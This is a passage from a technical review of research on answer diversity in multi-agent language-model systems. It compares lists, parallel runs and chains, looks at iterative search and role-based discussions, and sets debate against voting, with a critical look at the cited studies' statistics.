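Lists are also cheaper, especially when generating many perspectives. Cui and colleagues estimate that for 16 perspectives, parallel runs cost 8.5 times as much as list generation, and the chain costs 12.1 times as much. For two perspectives, the ratios were only 1.6 and 1.7. They assume that an output token costs four times as much as an input token, which was a common price ratio.

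Most of the extra tokens are input tokens. A list needs the instructions, the question and the previous answers once per round, whereas sixteen agents need them sixteen times. The parallel agents used 18.5 times as many input tokens as the list and 1.6 times as many output tokens. The chain's prompts also grew within each round, so it used 27 times as many input tokens as the list, along with 1.8 times as many output tokens.

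The difference in written tokens might affect the diversity scores. Some of the difference could be formatting that every separate call has to repeat. But if the list's sentences were also shorter, they would contain less of the shared background that makes answers to the same question look alike, which would raise the list's Vendi score for a reason unrelated to its ideas.

The methods also differ in speed. Troshin and colleagues point out that parallel calls can run at the same time if enough hardware is available. A chain has to finish each call before it starts the next. A list takes a single call, but the model still writes the answers one after another, and it slows down as the text gets longer.

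### What happens to quality

A list might gain variety by including bad answers. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4o to check about 210,000 answers for strict logical errors, such as self-contradiction. The answers came from the lists and the parallel runs, but not the chains. GPT-4o flagged 74 answers, 60 of them from parallel runs, so the researchers found no sign that lists made more errors.

GPT-4o's screening probably missed most errors. Two people checked the 74 answers it had flagged and 326 random answers it had passed. They agreed that 32 of the 400 contained errors, and GPT-4o had flagged 28 of these. The paper treats this as a high detection rate, but the other four errors came from a small sample of the passed answers. If the rest contain errors at the same rate, about 2,600 of the 210,000 answers have errors that both people would recognise. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate,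 but the true number is almost certainly much larger than 74. The paper does not say which arrangement produced the four errors, so the audit is only weak evidence that lists are as sound as separate runs. The audit also did not assess whether the ideas were good.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* measured quality more directly and found that it fell. For each prompt, it collected 50 answers by asking for one at a time, two at a time, or as many as the model could give. It counted distinct answers with the classifier from NoveltyBench and rated quality from 1 to 10 with a reward model. These are the results for real chatbot prompts, averaged over 18 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

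| Answers requested per call | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| As many as possible | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

The last column shows the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of what 50 distinct, perfect answers would score. This share nearly doubled, so the list helps a user who wants many usable options, but its lower average quality makes it worse for someone who will read only one answer. On a smaller, hand-picked set of prompts, the average answer length also fell from 49.3 to 17.1 when models listed as many answers as possible, so some of the lower ratings may reflect missing detail rather than worse ideas.

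Newer models may lose less quality when asked for a list. *Gacha Decoding* tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and counted an answer towards diversity only if its quality exceeded 95% of the average for ordinary separate runs on the same prompt. Even with this filter, a plain request for a list often beat the earlier methods in the comparison, including verbalized sampling and prompts with assigned personas. The researchers had tuned the length of the lists beforehand, which probably contributed to the result.

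### When a list becomes too long

According to *Gacha Decoding*, a model can list only so many distinct options before the items start to repeat or get worse, and lists work better for short chat answers than for stories. Using several shorter lists avoids the length limit but brings back the original problem, because separate lists differ only through random sampling. When the researchers removed that randomness by always choosing the most probable token, the diversity of list methods fell sharply.

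Kang and Zhang describe a related difficulty with long solutions to mathematics or coding problems. When a model writes several complete solutions in one output, later ones tend to reuse steps from earlier ones and are incomplete on their own. To avoid this, they have the model list short sketches of different methods, then expand each sketch in a separate run without access to the others. Only the sketches need to be written in sequence, so the method keeps most of the speed of parallel runs.

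*Gacha Decoding* replaces the single list of answers with a series of smaller lists. For a story, the model first decides which choices will shape it, such as the setting and the main character. It then lists options for the first choice, and a program picks one at random. The model uses that pick when it lists options for the second choice, and the process continues until the plan is complete. If the setting is ancient Rome, for example, the model can list a senate conspiracy as a plot, which might never have appeared on a general list of plots.

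With Claude Opus 4.8 and 128 answers per chat prompt, this method had an average Vendi score of 10.61. The score fell to 7.96 when the model made each choice without seeing its earlier choices, and to 7.61 when it listed complete plans. It fell furthest, to 5.34, when the model chose from its own options instead of having a random number pick one, because it favoured options near the middle of the list. In this method, the model writes each answer without seeing any others, so showing it earlier answers is only one way to increase spread. In the same study, about 55 answers from this method matched the spread of 256 answers from ordinary lists.

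### Limits of the comparison

The experiments so far used a single model in each group. An agent running a different model might contribute ideas that the first would never list, and isolation would then matter less. The evidence is mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* divided the 50 answers between the two models with the best overall results, and each model wrote its own lists. Compared with using only the best model, this raised the share of the maximum score from 23.8% to 25.6% on the chatbot prompts but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on the hand-picked ones.

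Cui and colleagues' experiment also used tasks with many acceptable answers, and each answer was a single sentence. The results are therefore only weak evidence about long proposals. They can't show whether agents make independent errors, because a question about life without gravity has no reference label.

On the mathematics problems, which do have right answers, the more varied sets of solutions were no more likely to include a correct one. Troshin and colleagues report that with Qwen3-4B, at least one solution was correct in 95% of sets from parallel runs, 91% of lists and 90% of chains. Parallel runs had the highest figure with all five models. The lists contained fewer solutions, which gave them fewer chances to include a correct one, and some failures may have come from the program that extracted the answers. But most of the chains produced about as many solutions as the parallel runs,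 with much more varied arithmetic, and still included a correct one less often.

Another weakness of using lists as a check is that models with a thinking mode reasoned privately only once in the list condition, before writing all the solutions. If a model misreads the problem at that stage, the error can affect every solution on the list, even when the steps look different.

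## When does seeing earlier answers reduce diversity?

Cui and colleagues told every agent to avoid repeating earlier answers. Many systems instead show agents earlier work so that they can improve it or agree on a joint result, and the answers often become more alike. The size of this effect depends on whether one compares successive versions in a single chain or the finished results of many separate chains.

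### Chains that improve a solution

Some research systems have a language model search for better algorithms by revising its own earlier attempts. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, studied such searches on five tasks whose solutions a program can score. Two were to design cloud-computing algorithms, one for moving data cheaply between providers and one for finishing a job by its deadline on discounted servers that may become unavailable. The other three were to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their diameters is as large as possible, to find a short tour of 100 cities, and to write a prompt that helps a small model solve grade-school mathematics problems.

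In the sequential condition, the search program kept a collection of up to 15 solutions. At each step it put some of them into a prompt, asked the model for a better one, and added the result to the collection. Once the collection was full, the program dropped the solution with the lowest score. The researchers built twelve versions of this program by combining four prompts with three ways of choosing which solutions to show. In the parallel condition, the model revised the same starting solution in many separate calls and never saw the results of the other calls. Both conditions had the same token budget for each task, between 150,000 and 2 million tokens.

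The study measures diversity as mean pairwise distance, calculated for the chains over a moving window of 15 consecutive solutions (six for circle packing) and averaged across the twelve versions. Diversity fell as the chains went on and was generally lower than in the parallel runs. The researchers call this mode collapse, a term other papers use for the effect of preference training.

The fall along the chain is better evidence than the gap between the two conditions, because the figure for parallel runs covers all the solutions, while the figure for the chain covers only a window. Solutions close together in a chain tend to share recent ancestors, so those in a window can be similar even when the chain as a whole varies widely. For example, if a solution consists of ten design choices and each revision replaces one at random with something new, two versions one step apart share 90% of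 their choices. The average pair shares about 60% in a window of 15 versions, but only about 11% in a whole chain of 150.

The same example shows that revision doesn't have to reduce diversity. A chain that changed at random would be equally diverse in every window, so the measured fall needs another explanation. The rule that keeps the highest-scoring solutions may be one cause. Once one solution is clearly ahead, its descendants can fill the collection, and the model then sees little else. The edits may also get smaller as solutions improve, because there are many ways to improve a poor solution, while a good one may need only a different number in one line. Sakarvadia and colleagues hypothesize that the earlier solutions in the prompt make each new one more similar to them.

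### Narrow searches can still find better solutions

On every task, several of the twelve sequential programs beat the parallel runs. This comparison favours the sequential approach, because it tried twelve programs against only two parallel prompts. The winning programs also differed between tasks and models. Chains usually did better on the tour of cities, but parallel runs usually did better on circle packing, so someone choosing one sequential program in advance could not count on beating the parallel runs.

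Sakarvadia and colleagues tried five rules for keeping the collection varied, which should help if narrowing is the main obstacle. One rule rejected exact copies. Two others rejected any new solution whose similarity to an existing one exceeded a limit, 0.95 for one rule and 0.8 for the other. The last two used the same limits but let a language model overrule the rejection if it judged the solutions meaningfully different. The table shows diversity over whole runs and the best result in each run, averaged over the twelve programs. The last column gives the range across the five rules.

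| Task | Diversity, no rule | Diversity, with rules | Best result, no rule | Best result, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling (cost, lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.06 | $91.94 | $91.68 to $95.93 |
| Data transfer (score, higher is better) | 0.127 | 0.142 | 0.0098 | 0.0097 to 0.0098 |
| Tour of cities (length, lower is better) | 0.095 | 0.100 | 1,719 | 1,721 to 1,777 |
| Circle packing (total diameter, higher is better) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 2.04 to 2.34 |
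| Prompt writing (accuracy, higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 53% | 51% to 53% |

The rules did not consistently improve results, and results on circle packing got worse under all five. But this is a weak test of whether diversity helps, because the rules hardly changed diversity except on the scheduling task. Rejecting a solution only keeps it out of the collection, and the model can keep writing similar ones.

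The scores of the first 15 solutions predicted the final result better. Part of this relationship is automatic, since a run's best solution can be among its first 15, so the researchers tested the effect of changing the starting point. They used part of the budget for parallel runs, selected the best 15 solutions after removing near-copies, and gave them to the sequential programs as the initial collection. When enough of the budget was left for the sequential stage, this produced better results on average than using the whole budget for either approach alone.

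Making the initial collection more varied than this, through stricter limits on similarity, forced the program to accept solutions with lower scores, and the final results were worse. The researchers suggest switching from the parallel stage once its best score has nearly stopped improving. They chose the rule's thresholds partly from the curves for these same tasks, so it may work less well on new ones.

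Three existing search programs, ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything, were also started from the single best solution found in a parallel stage. This raised their final scores by 2% to 21% without increasing the total budget.

A search with a better starting point may still narrow, but around different solutions. On the data-transfer task, the most successful third of the runs were slightly more varied than the rest at first, but they also lost diversity later. Once a search settles around a good solution, it can use its remaining attempts to refine it. Low diversity late in a chain is therefore a problem mainly for someone who wants several alternatives or whose chain started badly, since a search that settles around a poor solution may never find anything better.

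### Roles and authority in discussions

Agents also build on earlier text when their discussion must end in one joint proposal. In the largest experiment on this, Chen and colleagues generated more than 10,000 research proposals across all their settings. They compared five kinds of group, mostly using DeepSeek-V3, which also rated 60 proposals from each kind of group on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Group | Vendi score, all topics pooled | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
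|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students as equals | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The gap in quality between students and experts is about one and a half standard deviations, because the judge gave most proposals very similar ratings. Chen and colleagues call the differences in quality modest because overall quality varied by only 0.62 points, or about 6% of the scale, while the pooled Vendi score varied by 74%, but these percentages are not comparable.

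The students' proposals were also less novel individually, even though their pool was more varied. They scored much higher on workability, which suggests that their variety did not come from fanciful projects. The students' pool might be better for choosing a feasible project from a long list, but someone who will read only one proposal might prefer the experts'. No person rated the quality of these proposals, however.

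Chen and colleagues attribute the narrower pools to authority, and their transcripts show how a leader could have this effect. In one discussion about reinforcement learning, the leader asked one collaborator to cover the balance between exploring and exploiting, and the other to cover problems of scale. Neither suggested a different direction, and the final title combined themes from their discussion of those topics. Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on..." in about 61% of the sessions with a leader, and with phrases of disagreement in fewer than 1%. Their contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening. In the student groups, the average similarity between later contributions and the first speaker's opening was 0.44.

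These groups differed in discussion length as well as authority. The students wrote about 1,200 words per discussion and the two collaborators about 340, mainly because the students had more turns. A longer discussion has more opportunities to move away from its first ideas. The pooled scores also fit the authority explanation poorly, since the groups with an explicit leader had the second most varied pool.

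Authority is even harder to use as an explanation for the similarity of the expert groups' proposals, because the paper mentions no leader in its description of them. The task alone may have made their proposals similar. Asking experts from several fields to combine their knowledge invites the same kind of project every time, and the neuroscience titles repeatedly combined multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use. Across all topics, the experts' 924 titles contained 729 different words, fewer than the 958 in the students' 632 titles.

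In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues gave all the agents in a group equal standing and varied only whether the prompt described them as senior or junior. The senior groups' proposals were slightly more varied, with an average Vendi score per topic of 3.02, compared with 2.89 for the junior groups. Giving firm instructions instead of open questions made no significant difference. They conclude that expertise reduces diversity only when it comes with a hierarchy.

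The best support for an effect of leadership comes from a comparison at three temperatures. The table gives average Vendi scores per topic.

| Temperature | Senior researchers without separate roles | A leader and two collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| 0.7 | 3.09 | 2.29 |
| 1.0 | 3.45 | 2.79 |

The groups with a leader scored lower each time. But both kinds of group were more varied at a temperature of 0.3 than at 0.7, although a lower temperature should make answers more alike. The runs at 0.7 came from the original experiment and the others were new, so an unnoticed difference between the batches may have shifted the scores by 0.3 to 0.5. That is as large as some of the effects the paper attributes to group structure.

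The paper is also inconsistent about the groups without separate roles. The temperature comparison gives them 3.09 per topic, but a comparison with mixed-model groups elsewhere in the paper implies only 1.66 for what should be the same condition. The higher score would make them the most varied of the five groups, above the student groups at 2.76, while the lower score would make them the least varied. The new runs give some support to the claim that a leader narrows the pool, but the full ranking of the five groups is uncertain.

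### Groups that mix models

Chen and colleagues also ran discussions in which the three agents used different models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4). Diversity per topic rose from 2.20 to 2.94 in the expert groups and from 2.29 to 2.62 in the groups with a leader, though the second increase could be due to chance. In the student groups it went from 2.76 to 2.64. The researchers infer that mixing models reduces polite agreement, and that student groups have little of it to begin with.

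However, these mixed groups wrote only 25 proposals on each of five topics, while the single-model groups wrote 50 on each of 20. A smaller set tends to have a lower Vendi score, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of mixing models. When the researchers ran mixed student groups on all 20 topics with 50 proposals each, the score was 3.40, and on 19 of the topics it was higher than with DeepSeek-V3 alone. Mixing models seems to make student groups' proposals more diverse too.

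### Separate first drafts

If seeing other agents' text makes a group converge, having the agents write their first drafts separately should keep their answers more varied. People use this procedure in meetings, where it is called the nominal group technique. Chen and colleagues tested a version in which agents first wrote drafts separately and then discussed them. These discussions started with more varied contributions than ordinary ones did. They conclude that this and other designs that preserve independence consistently yield higher diversity.

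A table in the paper's appendix shows the opposite for the finished proposals. It compares separate first drafts with discussions in which three agents took turns and saw everything from the start. The scores are averages per topic.

| Model and role | Full visibility | Separate first drafts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, first-year PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
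| GPT-5.1, experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Separate drafts led to a narrower pool on all 20 topics with the senior researchers, but the difference with the students was small enough to be due to chance.

Both results can be true because the ideas raised within a discussion and the final proposals across discussions are different sets. For example, a model's first idea might be A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, and a group of three agents must settle on one. If the agents speak in turn and the others follow the first speaker, each discussion contains only one idea. Over many discussions, 70% of the final proposals are A and 30% are B, an effective number of 1.84. If the agents instead write separately and adopt the majority's idea, 63% of the groups start with both ideas. But the groups choose A in 78% of the discussions, and the effective number across final proposals falls to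 1.69.

When agents write separately, each discussion starts with more variety, but a vote then removes it by selecting the answer most typical of the model. When agents follow the first speaker, the discussion can be narrow, but the first speaker will sometimes say something unusual. No one has shown that the agents in this experiment behaved like those in the example, but the mechanism would explain both measurements. It also implies that a user who wants the variety of separate drafts should keep the drafts themselves.

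Something similar can happen later in a discussion. Chen and colleagues report that the group's general direction became more stable from round to round while the individual texts became less alike. They interpret this as agents refining a direction they have agreed on. For instance, a group might settle on predicting when a model will make a mistake, and then one agent might discuss data, another evaluation and a third cost. Their contributions would have less and less in common, but the group would still produce one proposal about predicting mistakes. If most groups settle on that direction, the pool of proposals stays narrow even if the contributions within each discussion differ widely.

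The researchers also tried splitting the agents into new random subgroups each round. Later in the discussion, these agents maintained the highest share of critical contributions, as rated by a language model. This share measures disagreement within a discussion, but it does not show whether separate discussions reach different conclusions.

### Larger groups

Adding agents made the pool of proposals only slightly more diverse, with an average Vendi score per topic of 3.09 for groups of three and 3.32 for groups of seven. The small increase seems real, since the score rose on 17 of the 20 topics. A shortage of possible ideas does not explain why the increase was small, because topics with more varied proposals from groups of three gained no more from extra agents than the others did.

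For a user, the more important drawback is that each discussion yields one proposal, however many agents take part. Twenty-one agents could form three groups of seven and write three proposals, or seven groups of three and write seven. Because the pools are so similar in diversity, the seven proposals would almost certainly contain more ideas than the three.

### Critique that increases variety

Revision can also make finished ideas less alike. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini proposed research ideas on seven topics, criticised them and revised them. Each setting produced 100 ideas per topic, from 20 separate trials of five ideas each. The researchers then removed every idea whose similarity to another exceeded 0.8 and reported the share that remained.

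| Rounds of critique and revision | Share of ideas that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| One | 77% |
| Two | 80% |
| Three | 85% |
| Four | 86% |

Most of the increase came in the first three rounds. Having several critics comment at once before a single revision helped less, and 80% remained with three critics and 79% with four. Giving the agent that wrote and revised the ideas a specialist role, such as a physicist who works on AI, raised the share from 77% to 81%. When the critic was the specialist instead, the share was 76%.

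This result and the narrowing of improvement chains can both hold because the two studies compare different texts. Ueda and colleagues compared only the last versions of different ideas. In the example with ten design choices, two chains that start from the same draft and change at random share 81% of their choices after one revision each, 53% after three and 43% after four. Successive versions within each chain still share 90%. More revisions can therefore make the last versions of different chains less alike, even though each version stays close to the one before.

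Each trial also used its own random selection of ten papers, so the agents had different material to develop from one trial to the next. Groups that start from the topic alone don't have this variation.

Some of the gain may not come from new ideas. Critics tend to ask for details, and two proposals for the same method can fall below the 0.8 limit once one specifies medical questions and the other legal ones. Neither people nor a classifier checked whether the remaining ideas were distinct. The extra rounds also did little to improve quality. When GPT-4 compared proposals from three rounds with those from one, the three-round proposals filled 52% of the top ten places and 50% of the top forty, where equal quality would give 50%.

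In the master's thesis *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) tested whether groups of Llama 3 models do better when they begin with one solution and refine it or when every agent proposes its own. The questions had known answers, in subjects such as science, logic and mathematics. Separate solutions made the answers more diverse and improved the group's results, while longer discussions made the results worse.

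This is consistent with the narrower pools in the research-proposal experiment. A group answering a factual question needs at least one member to propose the right answer so that the others can recognise it, and separate drafts make this more likely. There is no benefit in 50 such groups reaching different conclusions.

### Instruction or visibility?

The effect of visible answers may depend on the instruction, which would reconcile these results with the success of lists and chains. Earlier answers show a model what to avoid when it is asked to add something different, and what to keep when it is asked to improve or agree.

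The two most relevant experiments fit this explanation. Each used the same instruction throughout and varied what the model could see. Cui and colleagues told all their agents to avoid redundancy, and answers became more varied when agents could see earlier ones. Sakarvadia and colleagues asked for improvements, and solutions became less varied when the prompt included recent results instead of just the starting solution.

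However, the studies differed in more than the instruction. One used single-sentence answers to open questions, while the other used mostly code and measured diversity differently. The search programs also favoured high-scoring solutions, which could make a chain less diverse whatever the prompt asked for. A program that always showed agents the most popular answers might make their answers somewhat less diverse even if they were told to differ.

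The explanation also applies only to answers within one chain or group, not to how much the final results of separate groups will differ. In the research-proposal experiment, the groups with full visibility were each working towards a joint result, yet their proposals varied more across groups than separate drafts did. Differences between groups depend more on whether something sends each group in its own direction, such as an unusual first speaker or a different set of papers.

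Researchers could separate the effect of instructions from the effect of seeing earlier answers by varying both with the same model and tasks. They would tell half of the agents to write something different from other answers, and the other half to write the best answer they can, improving on any they are shown. Within each half, some agents would see earlier answers from their group, and others would see the same amount of text about an unrelated question, so that prompt length could not explain the result. The program would choose the earlier answers at random, regardless of score. All the groups would write the same number of answers, and the researchers would count the distinct ideas in each group.

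| Explanation | Effect of seeing answers when asked to differ | Effect of seeing answers when asked to improve |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction decides how agents use what they see | More diversity | Less diversity |
| Any visible answer pulls new ones towards it | Less diversity | Less diversity |
| Only the instruction matters | No change | No change |
| Selecting high scorers caused the narrowing | More diversity | Little or no change |

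Researchers could test the last explanation directly by repeating the improvement condition but showing agents the highest-scoring answers. If diversity fell only in that version, designers could let agents see each other's work while improving it, as long as the program did not keep showing them the current highest-scoring answers.

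## Does more diversity produce better final answers?

### Finding a right answer and choosing it

A programmer who can test every candidate program needs only one that works, so extra variety rarely does harm. Most people who collect several AI answers have no such test and must settle on one answer in some other way. Their accuracy then depends on two quantities:

final accuracy = coverage × selection rate

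A question is covered if the set of answers contains a right one. The selection rate is the share of covered questions for which the user or program picks a right answer. A more varied set can raise coverage but make selection harder.

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested an agent running on GPT-4.1 on the 165 validation questions of GAIA. One run answered 55.8% of the questions correctly, and at least one of four runs was right on 69.1%. The team then tried three ways of choosing among four runs. A vote was right on 56.8% of questions, a language model that scored each answer separately on 59.4%, and a language model that compared all four answers at once on 63.0%.

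The vote may have produced no more right answers than the single run. Its 56.8% corresponds to 92 right answers out of 162, and the single run's 55.8% to 92 out of 165, so the vote's score probably leaves out three questions. The coverage figure also fits 162 questions, 112 of which received at least one right answer. If all these figures come from the same runs, the selection rate was 82% for the vote and 93% for the side-by-side comparison.

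The team also formed a mixed group, with one run each from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other three models scored only 42% to 50% alone, but coverage rose to 74.5% because they solved some questions that repeated runs of GPT-4.1 missed. But a random choice from the mixed group would be right only 48% of the time, compared with 56% for the GPT-4.1 runs. To reach a final accuracy of 63.0%, a selector would have to pick the right answer on 85% of the covered questions. The team gives no final accuracy for the mixed group, so it is unclear how much of the extra coverage would lead to correct final answers.

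### Averaging and voting

Numerical answers avoid the problem of selection, because a program can average them. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) exactly how disagreement then reduces error. For forecasts f_1 to f_n with average f̄, and a true value y,

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the average forecast. The first term on the right is the typical squared error of a single forecast. The second term, which they called the ambiguity, measures how widely the forecasts spread around their average.

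Suppose two forecasters predict tomorrow's temperature, which turns out to be 20 degrees.

| Forecasts | Average | Typical squared error | Ambiguity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 and 25 | 21 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| 23 and 25 | 24 | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| 13 and 29 | 21 | 65 | 64 | 1 |

In the first two rows, one forecaster is off by 3 degrees and the other by 5. The average is much more accurate in the first row because one forecast is too high and the other too low, so their errors partly cancel. The third row has four times the ambiguity of the first, but its average is no more accurate, because the error of the individual forecasts rose by as much as the ambiguity did.

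Since the ambiguity is never negative, the average always does at least as well as the typical forecast, but it can do worse than the best one. In the second row, the forecast of 23 has a squared error of 9, compared with 16 for the average.

This formula does not carry over to votes, because a vote is either right or wrong and errors cannot partly cancel. Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question and one disagrees with the other two. If the lone agent is wrong, the agents' average error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0. If the lone agent is right, the average error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1. The same amount of disagreement puts the vote's error 1/3 below the average in the first case and 1/3 above it in the second.

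Over many questions, the result depends on where the errors fall. In these examples, each of three agents gets two of six questions wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Questions the vote gets right |
|---|---|
| All three agents miss the same two questions | 4 |
| Each agent misses a different two | 6 |
| Exactly two agents miss each of three questions | 3 |

The last group is more diverse than three copies of one agent, but its votes are less accurate.

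### Voting against debate

Agents could also try to find the right answer by discussing the question. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effects of discussion and voting. Five agents running on the same model first answered each question independently. In the voting condition, a program took the most common answer. In the debate conditions, the agents revised their answers for two, three or five rounds before voting. Depending on the condition, they saw all the other agents' answers, only some of them, or a combined version from a central agent.

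The seven tests covered arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and judgments about which chatbot reply is better. The table gives average accuracy with and without the arithmetic test.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, all tests | Qwen2.5-7B, no arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B, all tests | Llama-3.1-8B, no arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
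| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| Best debate setting | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.9% | 67.4% |

With Qwen, voting beat debate overall only because of arithmetic, where the vote was right on 99% of questions and the debates on 43% to 84%. On the other tests, the best debate setting did about as well as the vote. With Llama, the best debate setting did worse than the vote, with or without arithmetic.

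Choi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit with a mathematical model. Each agent has a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After a round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it. For example, an agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. Suppose it then reads one answer from an agent with the same counts. Its probability of being right has a 60% chance of rising to 7/11 (63.6%) and a 40% chance of falling to 6/11 (54.5%), so the expected value is still 60%.

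Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The theorem requires that the agents whose answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as that agent. Identical agents that all see each other's answers meet this condition.

In this model, discussion can reduce the benefit of voting. If five agents answer independently and are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing their expected accuracy, the final vote is right 60% of the time.

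The model's main assumption is that agents count each other's answers without judging the reasons for them, so a correct proof and a confidently stated mistake count equally. People who favour debate expect the better argument to win more often, but the model excludes this possibility. The theorem shows what happens if agents ignore the quality of arguments, and only experiments can show whether they do.

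Choi and colleagues report that the agents' mean accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. Arithmetic may be an exception. A single Qwen agent started at 81% accuracy, but after three rounds in which the five agents saw every answer, their vote was right on 67% of the questions. At least three agents must have been wrong on each of the other questions, so the agents' mean accuracy was at most 80%. It was probably much lower, because agents that have debated tend to agree.

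In another experiment, whenever an agent gave the right answer, the program kept that answer for all later rounds. This raised Qwen's average accuracy to as much as 83.6%, which indicates how much better selection could help, but the method needs reference labels, so nobody could use it on new questions. Two practical substitutes used the majority's answer instead. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they sometimes adopted the majority's answer. Both improved on ordinary debate but reached only about 76%, no better than the plain vote.

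Giving the agents different personas did little to improve debate relative to voting. On medical questions, with personas such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. Without personas, debate led by slightly more on the same test, 81.6% to 79.4%. On grade-school mathematics, with a different set of personas, voting scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%.

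### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

If discussion adds little, a designer can try to make the voters more diverse. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, claim that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen identical ones. They tested groups of 2 to 16 agents, formed from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven benchmarks: GSM8K for mathematics, ARC for science, Formal Logic, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, and Pro Medicine.

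To explain the results, they introduce an "effective channel count", K*, which is the Vendi score computed from embeddings of each agent's full written reasoning.

The table shows the results for voting. The last two columns cover only ARC.

| What differs between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best average accuracy | K* | Accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.5% | 1.20 | 81.3% |
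| Personas | 8 | 66.0% | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Models | 4 | 71.5% | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Both | 2 | 76.9% | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas raised K* about three times as much as mixing models did, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. Across all the experiments, the correlation between K* and accuracy was 0.40, but it fell to 0.23 with a different embedding model. More varied reasoning therefore tends to accompany higher accuracy, but K* is a poor way to choose which kind of diversity to add.

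The headline claim also depends on a favourable baseline. The score for identical agents is an average over separate groups of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, so a weak model lowers it. A more detailed table in the paper allows a fairer comparison, though its averages run a few points higher. Two agents with different models and personas average 72.5% in that table, while sixteen agents that mix the same three models but share a prompt average 73.6%.

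A majority vote also cannot explain a gain from just two agents. Two agents either agree or tie, and breaking ties at random makes the pair's accuracy the average of the two agents' accuracies. But on GSM8K, the paper reports 50.8% for a single agent and 86.5% for a pair with different models and the same prompt. The pair may have returned its stronger member's answers, since Choi and colleagues measured 87.1% for a single Qwen2.5-7B agent on GSM8K.

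Some of the benefit of personas probably has little to do with diversity. On Formal Logic, GPT-5 mini scored 0% with two identical agents and 6% with sixteen. With personas, it scored 36% with two agents and 49% with sixteen. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model's answers without personas were probably missing or unreadable.

Yang and colleagues also report that a mixture of models beat the best single model on Formal Logic by up to 14.3 points. Both scores come from debates with eight agents, which had lowered the accuracy of Qwen and Llama. When groups with personas voted instead, the mixture scored between 1.6 points lower and 4.0 points higher than the best single model, depending on the number of agents.

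### Diversity among right and wrong answers

Yang and colleagues split K* into K_c, calculated only from agents that gave the right answer, and K_w, calculated only from those that gave a wrong one. Group size and type of diversity together explained 6% of the variation in accuracy between experiments. Adding K* raised this to 21%, while adding K_c instead raised it to 39%. Adding K_w as well made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that diversity helps when it consists of different routes to the right answer.

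This is plausible, but K_c would predict accuracy even if it had no effect on accuracy. An effective number rises with the size of the set, and the set of right answers is larger when more agents are right. Suppose twelve of sixteen agents are right, and every pair of answers within the right and wrong sets has a similarity of 0.8. K_c is then 2.50 and K_w is 1.80, although the right answers are no more varied than the wrong ones. A fair test would compare equal numbers of right and wrong answers. K_c also requires reference labels, so a user cannot calculate it for a new question.

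Varied wrong reasoning helps a vote if it leads to different wrong answers, but not if it leads to the same wrong answer. K_w does not distinguish between these cases.

### What the theory proves

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on information theory. If H is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, measured in bits, then no set of agents can supply more than H bits about it. For parallel agents, the paper derives a further upper limit:

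information ≤ the smaller of H and Σ m_b I_b

Here m_b is the number of calls to agents of type b, and I_b is the information from one such call. The values of m_b add up to the total number of calls, so the sum grows with every call, although the paper says that its limits do not depend on the number of calls. If H is 2 bits and each call supplies 0.2 bits, the limit is 2 bits for sixteen identical agents and 0.4 bits for two different ones. This result does not explain why identical agents stop improving early or why different ones do better.

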